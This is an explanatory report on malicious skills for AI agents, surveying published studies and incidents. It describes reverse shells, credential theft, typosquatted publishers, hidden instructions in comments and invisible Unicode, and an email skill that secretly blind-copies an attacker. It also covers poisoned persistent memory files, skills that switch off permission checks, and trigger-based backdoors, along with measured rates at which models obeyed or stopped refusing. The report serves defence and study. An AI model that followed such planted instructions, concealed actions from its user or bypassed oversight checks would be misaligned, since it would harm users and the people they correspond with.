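A fake prerequisite works only if the user or the agent downloads a second program from elsewhere. Other attackers put the harmful code in the skill itself, alongside code that performs the advertised task. A user who asks for betting odds, for example, gets the right answer and has little reason to investigate further.

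A skill called better-polymarket, which VirusTotal analyzed in February 2026, looks up odds on the betting site Polymarket. Its main script has more than 460 lines of valid, well-organized Python that fetch real data and format the prices. The attack starts in a function called warmup, a name that suggests harmless preparation. That function leads to another, supposedly for finding a market, which contacts the attacker's server. When VirusTotal's researchers queried the server, it returned a single line of code that opens a reverse shell.

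The script calls warmup before it reads what the user asked for. An agent that has never used the skill may run the script just to see its help text, which is enough to give the attacker access. The connection runs in the background, so it can stay open after the agent has finished. The script also suppresses error messages.

### When the harmful part runs

The math-calculator skill also contains a reverse shell, which connects to a fixed address. Liu and colleagues show it on line 32 of the calculation script in an illustration, but describe it in their text as being in the skill's instruction file. They don't report what triggers it. Code in a script normally runs when the agent uses that script, so if the illustration is right, the first calculation may have started the reverse shell. If the code was in the instruction file, the agent would have had to run it as a command.

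Other skills in the same study ran their harmful code at different times. One called pptx started its reverse shell every 30 seconds, so closing the connection would have helped only briefly. Another, Hooks Automation, misused Claude Code's hooks, which run commands automatically before or after the agent's actions. Its code could therefore run even if the user asked for nothing related to the skill. It monitored everything the agent did, sent the results to outside servers and copied the agent's memory at the end of each session.

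Some attackers wrote harmful code that ran only in certain circumstances. A skill called Stealth Ops downloaded a second program only under conditions such as administrator rights, a computer name typical of a live business system, or a time outside working hours. Someone who tried it on a laptop in the afternoon might have seen nothing wrong. Two other skills stayed dormant until they received a codeword.

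The harmful step can also be in a command that the skill recommends. VirusTotal found a weather skill, evilweather, with a "quick one-liner" for trying it out. The command displayed the weather in London and then added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the computer accepts for remote login. VirusTotal describes this as a proof of concept. The command would give the attacker access only if it ran with administrator rights and the computer accepted remote logins from outside. Once added, the key would remain even if the skill were deleted.

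Liu and colleagues compared the behavior of each of the 157 malicious skills they studied with its documentation and found undocumented functions in 115 of them. Of these functions, 47.2 percent involved contacting a network address that the documentation didn't mention, while only 11 percent involved deliberately scrambled code. One skill, Flow Nexus, collected credentials and sent them to a service labeled "analytics". Most of the skills' developers apparently left the code readable and relied on nobody comparing it with the description.

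### Near-copies and borrowed brands

An attacker can copy a working skill instead of writing one. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, and the two texts are 98.3 percent similar. The attacker added three lines to the original 484, instructing the agent to run a backup script that silently uploads the user's files to an outside server. Making a backup before editing a file is sensible, so a reader could easily accept the extra step. A line-by-line comparison would reveal the addition immediately, but only to someone who knew the skill was a copy and had found the original.

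This copy was called "Full Upload Injected PPTX". A criminal looking for victims would be unlikely to choose that name, so it may have been an experiment.

One publisher was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills in the study and impersonated a different brand in each, across 15 industries including finance and healthcare. Impersonating a brand helps a credential thief because users expect a skill that connects to a company's service to ask for their login.

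All 85 skills shared 26 identical lines, including the slogan "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise never to transmit credentials. Yet 83 of them both collected credentials and downloaded and ran external code. The publisher adapted the visible parts to each brand but mostly reused the hidden instructions. The reuse saved work, but it also meant that anyone who found one fake could search for the shared lines and find the others.

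### Publisher names that resemble trusted ones

Careful users may check a skill's publisher as well as its name, so attackers can register a publisher name close to the real one.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign against users of Paperclip, an AI tool that comes with its own skills. The real project's GitHub account is paperclipai. On 2 July 2026, someone created an account named getpaperclipai and registered a web domain with a similar name. Many legitimate companies put "get" before their name in web addresses, so the addition looks ordinary. The same attacker later used the name browser-use-headless to impersonate Browser Use, another AI tool.

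The attacker copied Paperclip's entire source code, including the skills. The copied skills were harmless when skills.sh first recorded installations of them on 5 July. The next day, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project, where it would run if someone used the copied program. The skills themselves became malicious on 11 July, when the attacker put a new setup document in seven places. Anyone who reviewed them before then would have found faithful copies. The listings kept their existing install counts after the contents changed.

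Even on 11 July, the main skill files described only legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup document, which the agent was supposed to open when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills sent the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred to this document, so a skill could lead an agent to the malware without containing the command itself. The document also claimed that the attacker's copy was the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package.

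If an agent followed the document, it downloaded and ran an infostealer. The program checked 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer, or 108 on Windows, for login keys, cloud and GitHub credentials, .env files and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent whatever it found to the attacker. On 30 July, the attacker also set the malware to run automatically when someone installed the copied project's components.

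The attacker had less success on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Outside researchers and an Amazon scanning service caught the first malicious package there in under two hours, and a researcher caught the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity's researchers noticed them on 1 August, while they were collecting examples for a conference talk. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

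### What 1.7 million installs measured

By 2 August, the install counters for the copied Paperclip skills added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this isn't a count of people and that the number of victims is unknown.

The total counts some installations several times. Skills.sh keeps a separate counter for each skill, and several stood near 300,000. The trending list of 11 July included six skills from the family, and six counters of that size would add up to roughly the total. If most people installed the set together, the number of installations was closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. The number of people would be smaller still, because one person may install the same skills on several computers, and automated systems may reinstall them on every run.

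Not every installation led to a theft. Some took place before 11 July, although those users could have received the malicious setup document in a later update. After that date, a theft still required the agent to open and follow the document, or the user to install or run the attacker's copy of Paperclip.

The attacker may also have inflated the counters. One skill already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker's first public activity on GitHub. That is a high number for an unknown account, and researchers had already shown that download counts on ClawHub were easy to inflate. Zenity Labs doesn't allege that the attacker did this.

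Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports more than 14 million downloads from an operation called FakeGit, which used about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. The download figure covers the whole operation, but only a little over 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers. These fake skills and servers also appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogs.

### TrojanPony

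On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR Security described a campaign in which attackers passed off fakes as improved versions of popular skills and plugins for coding agents. AIR named the campaign TrojanPony after one of the copied skills, ponytail, whose fake was called ponytail-improved. Other fakes imitated agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills. Programmers often publish modified versions of each other's work on GitHub, so an "improved" copy from a stranger isn't unusual there.

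According to iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026), the first fakes appeared between 26 July and 1 August, from an account that has since disappeared. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the fakes worked like the originals apart from the malware, and that the originals were unaffected. Some fakes also looked popular. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars in total, according to the Chinese news report *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (IT之家, 2026), but AIR's researchers suspect someone inflated the number.

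ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains that the infection starts with a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, which each fake skill includes under a different name. The updater has a valid digital signature, which shows who made it and that nobody has altered it. When it starts, it loads a library, a file of shared code, from its own folder. The attacker has put a malicious library there, which the signature does not cover.

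The library sets Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore certain folders. It then installs a trojan called MopsStealer, which uses the name of a Windows component and creates scheduled tasks to restart itself after a reboot. The trojan can download more modules, including one that steals credentials.

As with the other working skills, the timing varies. Ponytail-improved starts the updater during installation, while the fake agents-council starts it each time the user calls the skill's main function. ThreatRoundup advises users to treat any Windows program or library in a skill's folder as a warning sign, which is useful because most shared skills contain no script, let alone a compiled program.

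ThreatFox's *MopsStealer*, an entry in a public malware database, lists the trojan as first seen on 18 October, about twelve weeks after the first fakes appeared. Other researchers may have detected it earlier under another name.

In November, the attacker started using the same malware in other places, including fake AI desktop apps and a supposed PC version of the video game GTA VI. AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November.

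| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Forks of the fake skills | 413 |
| Forks of the fake GTA VI, made by bots | 50 |
| Legitimate repositories altered by the attacker | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |
| The original fake GTA VI | 1 |

A fork, which is a copy of a repository in another GitHub user's account, can stay online after the original is gone. Hundreds of forks outlasted the account that first published the fakes. One fake was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November, with passes from three security scanners. The total of 487 is the number of places that offered the malware, not the number of computers infected, and 54 of the repositories were game or app lures rather than skills.

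### How a legitimate project becomes compromised

The 20 legitimate repositories all belonged to one developer. The attacker had obtained a GitHub token, which a program can use instead of a password, and used it to add the malware to the developer's projects. One project, learning-cmake, had 3,300 stars.

As with the takeover of an abandoned repository, the project keeps its real name, history and stars, so checking the author's reputation would not protect users. In this case the repository also still belongs to its real owner, so the usual advice to install only from the original author's repository would not help either.

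The attacker also added a workflow, a set of commands that GitHub runs automatically for a project. It sent secrets stored for the project's automated jobs to a Telegram chat. Such jobs use these secrets to publish software or access cloud services, so a thief may be able to use them to get into other systems.

ThreatRoundup doesn't explain how the attacker got the token. An infostealer, possibly the campaign's own, may have taken it from an infected computer. In that case, the attacker could keep spreading malware by using credentials stolen from one developer to infect projects that other developers download.

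Learning-cmake appears to be a programming tool tutorial, not a skill, so the 20 repositories can't all be counted as confirmed cases of compromised skills. But the same method would work on a skill, because an attacker with a token that gives write access to its repository could edit SKILL.md or add a script.

The owner of a stolen account is more likely to notice the attack than the owner of an abandoned repository, because unfamiliar changes appear in the project's history. Besides removing the malware, the owner has to cancel the token and replace every secret the workflow could read.

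VirusTotal recommends that users stay on a fixed version of a skill and review the changes before accepting a new one. This could have protected people who installed the Paperclip copies before 11 July, or one of the 20 projects before the attacker altered it. It would not have helped anyone who installed ponytail-improved with the malware already inside.

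## Harmful instructions written in the text of a skill

An instruction-level attack needs only a sentence in the skill's text, which the agent follows with tools its user gave it for ordinary work. Unlike fake prerequisites, reverse shells and trojans, it doesn't depend on a program running on the victim's computer.

### The email skill

One of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed was for sending email. Its SKILL.md had a section marked "CRITICAL" with instructions to send a blind copy to the attacker, hidden from the other recipients, as part of the normal procedure. The section also included instructions not to ask the user's permission and not to mention the copy ("do NOT mention in conversation"). Liu and colleagues published a reconstruction instead of the original wording. The rule covers messages with several recipients in the reconstruction, but every message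 in their description of the skill.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a draft contract to two colleagues. The agent matches the request to the skill's description and opens SKILL.md, which adds rules for sending email to its context, including one to blind-copy the attacker's address. The user said nothing about blind copies, so this rule doesn't contradict the request. The agent addresses the message to the colleagues, blind-copies the attacker, and sends it through the user's account, so the mail server handles it like any other message from a logged-in user. The agent then tells the user that the contract has been sent.

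The user sees only the agent's confirmation. Most mail programs keep blind-copied addresses in the sender's copy, so the attacker's address would probably be visible in the Sent folder. But people who hand their email to an assistant have little reason to look there. If the agent's software requires approval before sending, the approval prompt would still appear, because an instruction to the model doesn't switch off a check outside the model. The user could notice the attacker's address at that point, but only if the prompt listed every recipient.

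The user's contacts lose privacy too. An email reply usually quotes earlier messages, so the attacker would receive text written by people who never installed the skill.

### Why an agent might obey

Liu and colleagues point out that a human developer who read "do NOT ask user permission" in a manual would not obey it. An agent might, because people install skills for the agent to follow. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Skills Lie* that a model treats a skill's text as high-priority instructions for choosing its tools, not just as documentation.

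Legitimate email skills also contain rules of the same form, such as always adding a signature or copying the project archive, and some companies blind-copy sales messages to a customer database. The attacker's rule differs only in whose address it contains, and the agent may be unable to tell whose it is. The demand for secrecy is a better clue, since an honest author rarely needs to hide a routine step from the user.

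Some models notice such clues. When Trend Micro tested a fake installer, OpenClaw refused it when running one model and complied when running another. Liu and colleagues don't report which models followed the email skill's instructions or how many people used it. The skill's wording is good evidence of what its author wanted, but doesn't show how often the attack worked.

### What the instructions are for

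Some instructions override the user. AI Truthfulness Enforcer, another skill in the same study, contained five overrides, including a "MANDATORY ACTIVATION PROTOCOL", and a claim that it was impossible to bypass. Its author advertised it as a safety tool, which would have appealed to cautious people. The instructions in a skill called Slack Bridge banned the tool that the agent uses to ask its user questions, so an agent that followed them could not check with the user even if it had doubts. Other skills alter the agent's standing safety rules, which VirusTotal warns can change what an agent does the "next time it wakes up".

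Some skills instruct the agent to hide its actions from the user, which makes the skill's other harmful behavior harder to notice. Liu and colleagues counted 20 such instructions. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a skill file that directed the agent to send API keys (the passwords that programs use for online services), access tokens and configuration files to an outside address as "maintenance". It also directed the agent not to tell the user, supposedly because this could cause confusion about the security process. Making concealment seem considerate may make a model more willing to comply. The file had been in VirusTotal's collection for nearly two months with no detections. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra don't say whether anyone had installed it.

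That file and the email skill both send data out. An agent is useful to an attacker for this because it can find the data as well as send it. A script has to search for particular file names or patterns, but an agent can follow a general request for "configuration files" on a computer whose layout the attacker has never seen.

The most common instruction-level technique in the study was behavior manipulation, wording that changes the agent's decisions. Liu and colleagues recorded 119 instances and say attackers used it to keep agents from passing on security warnings. It can also bias an agent's advice, which is how one of the financial schemes below made money.

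### Plain view, comments and invisible characters

Most attackers didn't hide their instructions. Only 16 of the 632 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues labeled were instructions concealed in comments or invisible characters. Hiding text takes effort, and it gains an attacker little if users don't read SKILL.md.

An agent loads a skill's name and description at the start of a session, so an instruction in either can reach the model especially early. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that text in a description alone could get an agent to use its tools, though not reliably. The user would not have had to ask for anything related to the skill.

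An attacker can hide instructions in the comments of a SKILL.md file. The file is written in Markdown, which sites such as GitHub display as a formatted page. Comments don't appear on that page, so a person reviewing it misses them, but an agent that loads the raw file receives them.

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air with a harmless code-formatting skill and with a copy that contained an added comment. The comment told the model to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include keys), read credential files and send data to an outside address. The user asked only to format some code. Both models responded to the clean skill by asking for the code or its location, but with the comment added, both produced output that named at least one of the tools for the harmful actions.

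The researchers then added a short warning to the prompt that skills were untrusted, along with blocks on sensitive actions. Both models stopped proposing the harmful tools, and their output stated that they were ignoring suspicious hidden instructions.

This was a small test, with a single yes or no result for each model and condition, and no tool ran. Wang and colleagues also didn't try the warning with the clean skill, so they can't rule out that it would make a model reject harmless skills, which are useless if the agent won't follow them.

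**Invisible characters.** Unicode includes some characters that most programs don't display but certain models can read as ordinary letters. Embrace The Red used them to add instructions to a copy of OpenAI's skill on security best practices. Someone who opened the raw file in a normal editor would not have seen the added instructions. When a user called the altered skill, Claude Code began its reply with a planted phrase and ran a command that the user had not requested.

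For the demonstration, the tester had set Claude Code to approve shell commands automatically. About a week later, on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused. Anthropic's claude.ai website had no such protection for skills at around that time.

Embrace The Red also scanned ClawHub and OpenAI's collection of skills. The invisible characters there came from emoji and from test files for security scanners, and none of them spelled out instructions. This doesn't conflict with the 16 hidden instructions that Liu and colleagues found, because those came from other hubs and the count includes comments as well as invisible characters. In October, after an analysis of 35,878 skills, VirusTotal returned to the subject in a post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026).

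**Secondary files.** An author can also keep SKILL.md clean and put the harmful step in a file it refers to, as the attacker did with the copied Paperclip skills. A configuration file can have a similar effect without instructing the agent. Lark Agent, one of the skills in Liu and colleagues' study, came with a settings file that connected anyone who installed the skill to the attacker's workspace.

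### What the 84.2 percent figure counts

Liu and colleagues labeled 632 vulnerabilities by hand and recorded where in the skill each one appeared. SKILL.md contained 532 of them (84.2 percent), scripts contained 8.5 percent, and configuration files and other sources contained the remaining 7.3 percent. The researchers conclude that a scanner that examines only code will miss most vulnerabilities. They also argue that making a malicious skill takes about as much expertise as writing a phishing email, so far more people can do it than can develop an exploit.

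The study labeled only 209 of the 632 vulnerabilities as instruction-level, so most of the 84.2 percent found in SKILL.md were not attempts to manipulate the agent. Even if all 209 were in that file, it would contain 323 others, mostly commands that downloaded outside code, collected credentials or sent data away. Like ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites, these commands are code-level attacks even though they appear in SKILL.md.

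The publisher behind the 85 brand impersonations accounts for 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities, so it strongly affects the overall figure of 84.2 percent in SKILL.md. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 162 of the other 262 (62 percent) would be too. Most of the vulnerabilities from other publishers were therefore in SKILL.md as well, though the share could be well below 84.2 percent.

### Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers

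Liu and colleagues noticed that remote script execution and instruction override rarely appeared together. In remote script execution, a skill downloads code from elsewhere and runs it. In instruction override, a skill contains text meant to displace the instructions of the user or the system. The researchers called skills with only remote script execution Data Thieves and those with only instruction override Agent Hijackers.

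| | Overrides instructions | Does not override instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a remote script | 8 (both techniques) | 110 (Data Thieves) |
| Does not run a remote script | 16 (Agent Hijackers) | 23 (neither technique) |

The study expresses the pattern as an odds ratio of 0.11. Of the 24 skills that overrode instructions, 8 ran a remote script and 16 didn't, so the odds were 8 to 16, or 0.5. Of the 133 skills without an override, 110 ran a remote script and 23 didn't, which gives odds of about 4.8. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the techniques were unrelated, while a ratio near 0.1 means that the odds of finding a remote script were about ten times lower in skills with an override. (The counts in the table give 0.10. The published 0.11 may include a correction for small samples.)

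Data Thieves were far more likely than Agent Hijackers to collect credentials. Thirteen Data Thieves also scrambled their code to disguise it, which none of the Hijackers did. This makes sense, since an attack written as plain-language instructions may have no code to scramble.

Liu and colleagues say that Hijackers want control over the agent, not data. But the email skill, one of their main examples of a Hijacker, was meant solely to obtain other people's messages. The two names describe how an attack works better than what the attacker wants.

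One publisher may also account for much of the split. The statistical test treats the 157 skills as independent cases, but 85 of them came from the same template, and at least 83 of those downloaded and ran outside code. If none of the 85 contained an override, leaving them out would raise the odds ratio to roughly 0.4. With only 72 skills left, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Both kinds of attack exist, but it is less certain that attackers in general choose one and avoid the other.

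### Making money without malware

In the spring of 2026, Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that were designed to make money through the agent's behavior and installed no malware.

The first, money-radar, offered advice on foreign financial products to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It compared banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Each time someone used it, the agent first had to download a list of about 60 products from a website chosen by the publisher. Every product came with an affiliate link, which identifies who referred a customer so that the company can pay a commission. SKILL.md required the agent to always use those links.

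Affiliate links are common on comparison websites, and many are legitimate. Ordinary affiliate fraud takes over a link that somebody was already going to click. With money-radar, the agent produced both the recommendation and the link, so a user could easily mistake a sales list for the agent's own judgment. The instruction was written in Chinese and visible to anyone who opened the file.

The publisher could change the list at any time without touching the installed skill. It could therefore promote whichever company paid the most, and a user who read SKILL.md before installing the skill couldn't tell what the agent would recommend a month later. Unit 42 says the website had already appeared in campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful commands. It doesn't report that the publisher used the list for anything worse than affiliate links, or that any user lost money.

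The instructions in the second skill, letssendit, had agents send their own SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to a wallet that the operator controlled. The pooled money was for launching a "meme token", a cryptocurrency whose value depends on little except attention. Such tokens can start on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy more, so the earliest buyer pays the least.

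Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token would then go on public sale, where outsiders might mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and push the price up. The operator could then sell, leaving later buyers with tokens that were losing value. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme run through a network of agents.

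The people who installed letssendit could lose money because the operator bought ahead of them, and the outside buyers could lose money without using an agent. Some owners may have joined on purpose, hoping to profit by buying early. Unit 42 does not say how many agents took part or how much they paid in.

Both skills had passed the detection tools in use when Unit 42 examined them. Neither needed to steal a password or install a program, and a user may well want an agent to compare banks or buy cryptocurrency. A reviewer could have recognized the problem only by working out who profited from the instructions. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

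## Skills that weaken an agent's safety behavior

A malicious skill can do lasting damage without stealing anything if it leaves the agent less careful. The agent may stop asking permission, trust an address it would have questioned, or start taking its answers from a different model. Theft can then happen later, during ordinary work, possibly after the user has removed the skill.

### Files that load at every start

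OpenClaw keeps an agent's long-term settings in text files that both the user and the agent can edit. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, AGENTS.md contains its working rules, USER.md describes its owner, and MEMORY.md stores facts and preferences the agent has learned. Unlike a SKILL.md file, these persistent instruction files load in full at the start of every session, whatever the task.

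The agent has to write to these files in order to learn. If a user says she prefers short emails, the agent can note this, and next week's session will begin with that note. But Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZoneClaw* that nothing in the files marks how much authority a line should have. The model receives a rule from the user, the agent's own summary and a claim copied from a stranger's email as if they had equal authority.

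A skill can weaken an agent's safety behavior even after the user deletes it. Suppose its installer adds a rule to AGENTS.md that the agent may run commands without asking. Deleting the skill removes its folder but not this rule, so OpenClaw still loads it alongside the rules the user wrote. The rule applies to every task, including those unrelated to the skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that the agent has no basis for telling the skill's rule from the user's own, so the user has to clean up files like AGENTS.md as well as delete the skill.

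### Devinism

A skill called devinism used this method openly. It presents itself as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus", meant to show how ideas can spread among agents. According to VirusTotal, its local installation instructions have users download a script from an outside site and run it immediately. The script copies the skill into the local skills folder and adds "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which the agent then reads every time it runs.

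VirusTotal calls the result a "cognitive rootkit", after malware that hides deep in a system to preserve an attacker's access. It resembles a rootkit in that security software has little to detect, since no suspicious program has to keep running and no data has to leave the computer. However, the added lines are not hidden, and anyone who opens SOUL.md can read them.

VirusTotal reports no harm from devinism and doesn't say how many people ran the installer. It is concerned that another author could plant a rule for the agent to run commands without asking, favor an attacker's websites, or treat a later theft as a routine check. That author would still need to get the installer to run, just as the ClawHavoc attackers needed someone to follow their fake setup steps.

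### How much a planted line changes

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a working copy of OpenClaw. They connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the files on a Mac Mini, using only accounts they controlled. Security researchers wrote 12 harmful scenarios, such as sending a passport scan to a stranger or refunding every recent payment. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

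The researchers tested each scenario under three conditions: no planted text, harmful text in a skill's SKILL.md, and lines already planted in the persistent instruction files. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent took the harmful action. "Identity files" covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md.

| Model | Nothing planted | Text in SKILL.md | Lines in identity files | Lines in MEMORY.md |
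|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 75.0 | 93.1 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 40.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 60.8 | 80.0 |

Harmful text in SKILL.md had a large effect only on Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 almost always resisted it, but took the harmful action in most trials when the text was in its own files. It also ran harmful scripts from skills in every trial. A skill's script could therefore add text to those files that the model would have rejected in SKILL.md, and the model might follow it in a later session. Wang, Tu and colleagues didn't test that combination.

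The figures don't isolate the effect of the file, because the planted texts differed. One line in USER.md listed the attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the user later asked the agent to send its settings to "my backup location". Without that line, the agent would have had no address to use, and the researchers counted a request for missing information as a successful defense. The line also made the address look trustworthy. Wang, Tu and colleagues say the agent still recognized the data as sensitive but considered the destination authorized.

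Ma and colleagues tested the effect of memory more directly with a harmless habit. They planted a note in the agent's memory asking it to add a short review of risks and assumptions to its documents, then gave it 30 office tasks that didn't ask for one. The agent added the review in 14 of them. It added the review in four when another note in memory discouraged unrequested additions, and in none when the user's request overruled the planted note. A user can therefore override a planted note, but usually has to know what to forbid.

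### Skills that switched off safeguards

Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, some contained text meant to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards, and others changed the software around the model.

AI Truthfulness Enforcer and Slack Bridge, described in the previous section, took the first approach. The truthfulness tool's supposedly unbreakable rules and Slack Bridge's ban on asking the user questions were only text, so a model could ignore them. Liu and colleagues still rated all the truthfulness tool's overrides as critical. Across the malicious skills, they counted 35 attempts to bypass safety rules and 12 to take decisions away from the user.

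Three other skills used an option that turns off the coding agent's permission checks. The agent's software then no longer asks the user before running a risky command, so the skill doesn't need instructions telling the model to hide anything.

One of the three, Plan Refine, also routed all of the agent's requests to Claude through an outsider's server and replaced every version of Claude with another model. If a user had asked for help with a business plan, the plan would have gone to that server and the substitute model would have answered. Anthropic's safety training would not have applied, because Claude never received the request. Whoever ran the server could also have written commands into the replies, and no permission check would have stopped the agent from running them. Liu and colleagues don't report that this happened.

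*Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that a change to an agent's configuration affects everything the agent does afterwards, not just the tasks that use the skill. It cites two cases that the security company Check Point documented in Claude Code.

### Refusals with a harmful skill loaded

A skill can also make a model more willing to help with something it would normally refuse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *HarmfulSkillBench* (2026) with 200 skills for harmful purposes, 138 from public hubs and 62 they wrote themselves. The attacker in this study is the user, such as a fraudster who might install a skill that explains how to run a scam.

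The researchers gave six models the same harmful request with and without a relevant skill. In a third version, they loaded the skill and asked only for a plan to carry out its intended purpose, without stating any harmful goal. Across all 200 skills, the models refused an average of 59.6 percent of requests without the skill, 42.4 percent with it, and 9.75 percent in the third version.

Nearly all of the change came from 130 skills for prohibited activities such as cyberattacks and fraud. The percentages of refusals for those skills were:

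| Model | Harmful request, no skill | Same request, skill loaded | Skill loaded, purpose unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 99 | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 72 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 81 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 | 67 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74 | 45 | 0 |

The other 70 skills covered areas such as medical and legal advice, where AI companies' policies call for human review. The models almost never refused requests in these areas, with or without a skill.

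The first two columns use the same request, so the difference between them shows the effect of adding a skill. That effect ranged from one percentage point for GPT-5.4 Mini to 58 for GPT-4o. The third column also reflects a change in the request. Models that refused an openly harmful question often agreed to plan the same activity when its purpose appeared only in the skill.

Jiang and colleagues judged the agents' written plans but didn't have the agents carry them out. They also turned off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, so the results may not apply to agents that reason at length before acting. Each skill was in the model's context during the test, and nothing suggests that it would affect refusals in a later conversation without it.

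### Skills with hidden triggers

In *SkillTrojan*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built skills that ran hidden code only when a user's request contained a particular phrase. In the main test, the agent received a clinical question in ordinary language, wrote a query for a database of medical records and returned the result. The user still got a normal answer when the question triggered the hidden code.

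With GPT-5.2, the hidden code ran in 97.2 percent of the triggered cases. The rate was 74.7 percent with Qwen3-Max, 64.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 57.3 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the nine models tested, Qwen3-VL had the lowest rate, at 26.7 percent.

The altered skills also made most of the models better at the legitimate task. GPT-5.2 answered 89.3 percent of ordinary questions correctly with them installed and 73.0 percent with no skills. Someone who tested the skills without the trigger would have had good reason to keep them.

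Feng and colleagues argue that the attack's success depended on whether the model completed the skill's normal steps, not on whether it agreed to do harm. This may explain why a capable model offered little protection, but it doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered slightly more ordinary questions correctly than GPT-5.2, ran the hidden code much less often.

These skills bypassed the model's safety behavior without changing it. This was a code-level attack because code caused the harm, even though the skill's text steered the agent toward the necessary steps. An attacker would also need a real request to contain the trigger. A rare phrase might never come up, while a common one would make the attack easier to discover.

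### Whether this is a separate class of attack

Researchers classify these attacks differently. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* makes persistence its own category. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test set of risky skills from public marketplaces, has a category called control-plane hijacking for skills that redirect or expand control over an agent, its tools or its workflow. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies planting rules in long-term memory as memory and context poisoning, along with tampering with documents that an agent looks up.

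The survey's approach fits the planted lines better, since they work like any other prompt injection and the attacker doesn't need a skill to plant them. Ma and colleagues put false routing rules and recommendations in emails, chat posts, forum threads and marketplace listings that OpenClaw read during legitimate tasks. The agent saved them to memory, and the attack succeeded in a later session in 372 of 480 trials across four models. In one scenario, the agent added the attacker as a hidden recipient of the user's email. The malicious email skill in Liu and colleagues' study told agents to do the same.

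Persistence mainly makes the attack harder to trace and stop. By the time the agent sends the email, the message that planted the rule may be weeks old, and nothing in the current task looks suspicious. Blocking changes to the files also prevents the agent from learning. When Wang, Tu and colleagues told agents to wait for the owner's approval before editing the files, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 percent on average. But no model accepted more than 13.2 percent of legitimate updates.

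Ma and colleagues' own system, ZoneClaw, keeps outside claims in a separate part of memory until the agent has checked them against trusted information. It reduced successful attacks to 6 of 480, and the agent completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 cases. However, both defenses depend on the attacker having to go through the agent to change its memory. An installer like devinism's writes to the files directly, so an instruction to the model wouldn't stop it.

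The skills that turned off permission checks or replaced the model have more in common with older malware that disables antivirus software or intercepts a victim's web traffic than with prompt injection. Once the setting has changed, the attack doesn't depend on the model obeying hostile text.

Such attacks also seem to have been uncommon. Of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, 16, or about 10 percent, were Agent Hijackers. Excluding skills from the publisher of the 85 brand impersonations, the share would be 19 to 22 percent.

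The size of this group is not the number of skills that weakened safety behavior. The group includes the email skill, which was meant to obtain messages, and excludes Plan Refine, which the researchers discuss separately with other attacks on the agent's platform.

The study's method may also have missed skills whose effects appear later. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill several times but stopped after 60 seconds. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that this process had not confirmed and found that about eight (1.9 percent) were attacks that needed more than one session to work. If that sample was representative, about 80 of the 4,130 were such attacks, although some may not have involved the agent's safety rules.

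## Skills that ask agents to pass them on

An agent can also spread a skill by talking to other people's agents in a group chat or on a forum. Suppose a skill for planning meetings includes a line telling the agent to recommend the skill to every agent it meets. The agent posts the recommendation in a group chat, and a second agent installs the skill, reads the same line, and repeats the recommendation in its own chats. The skill keeps spreading as long as each new agent installs it and later remembers to recommend it.

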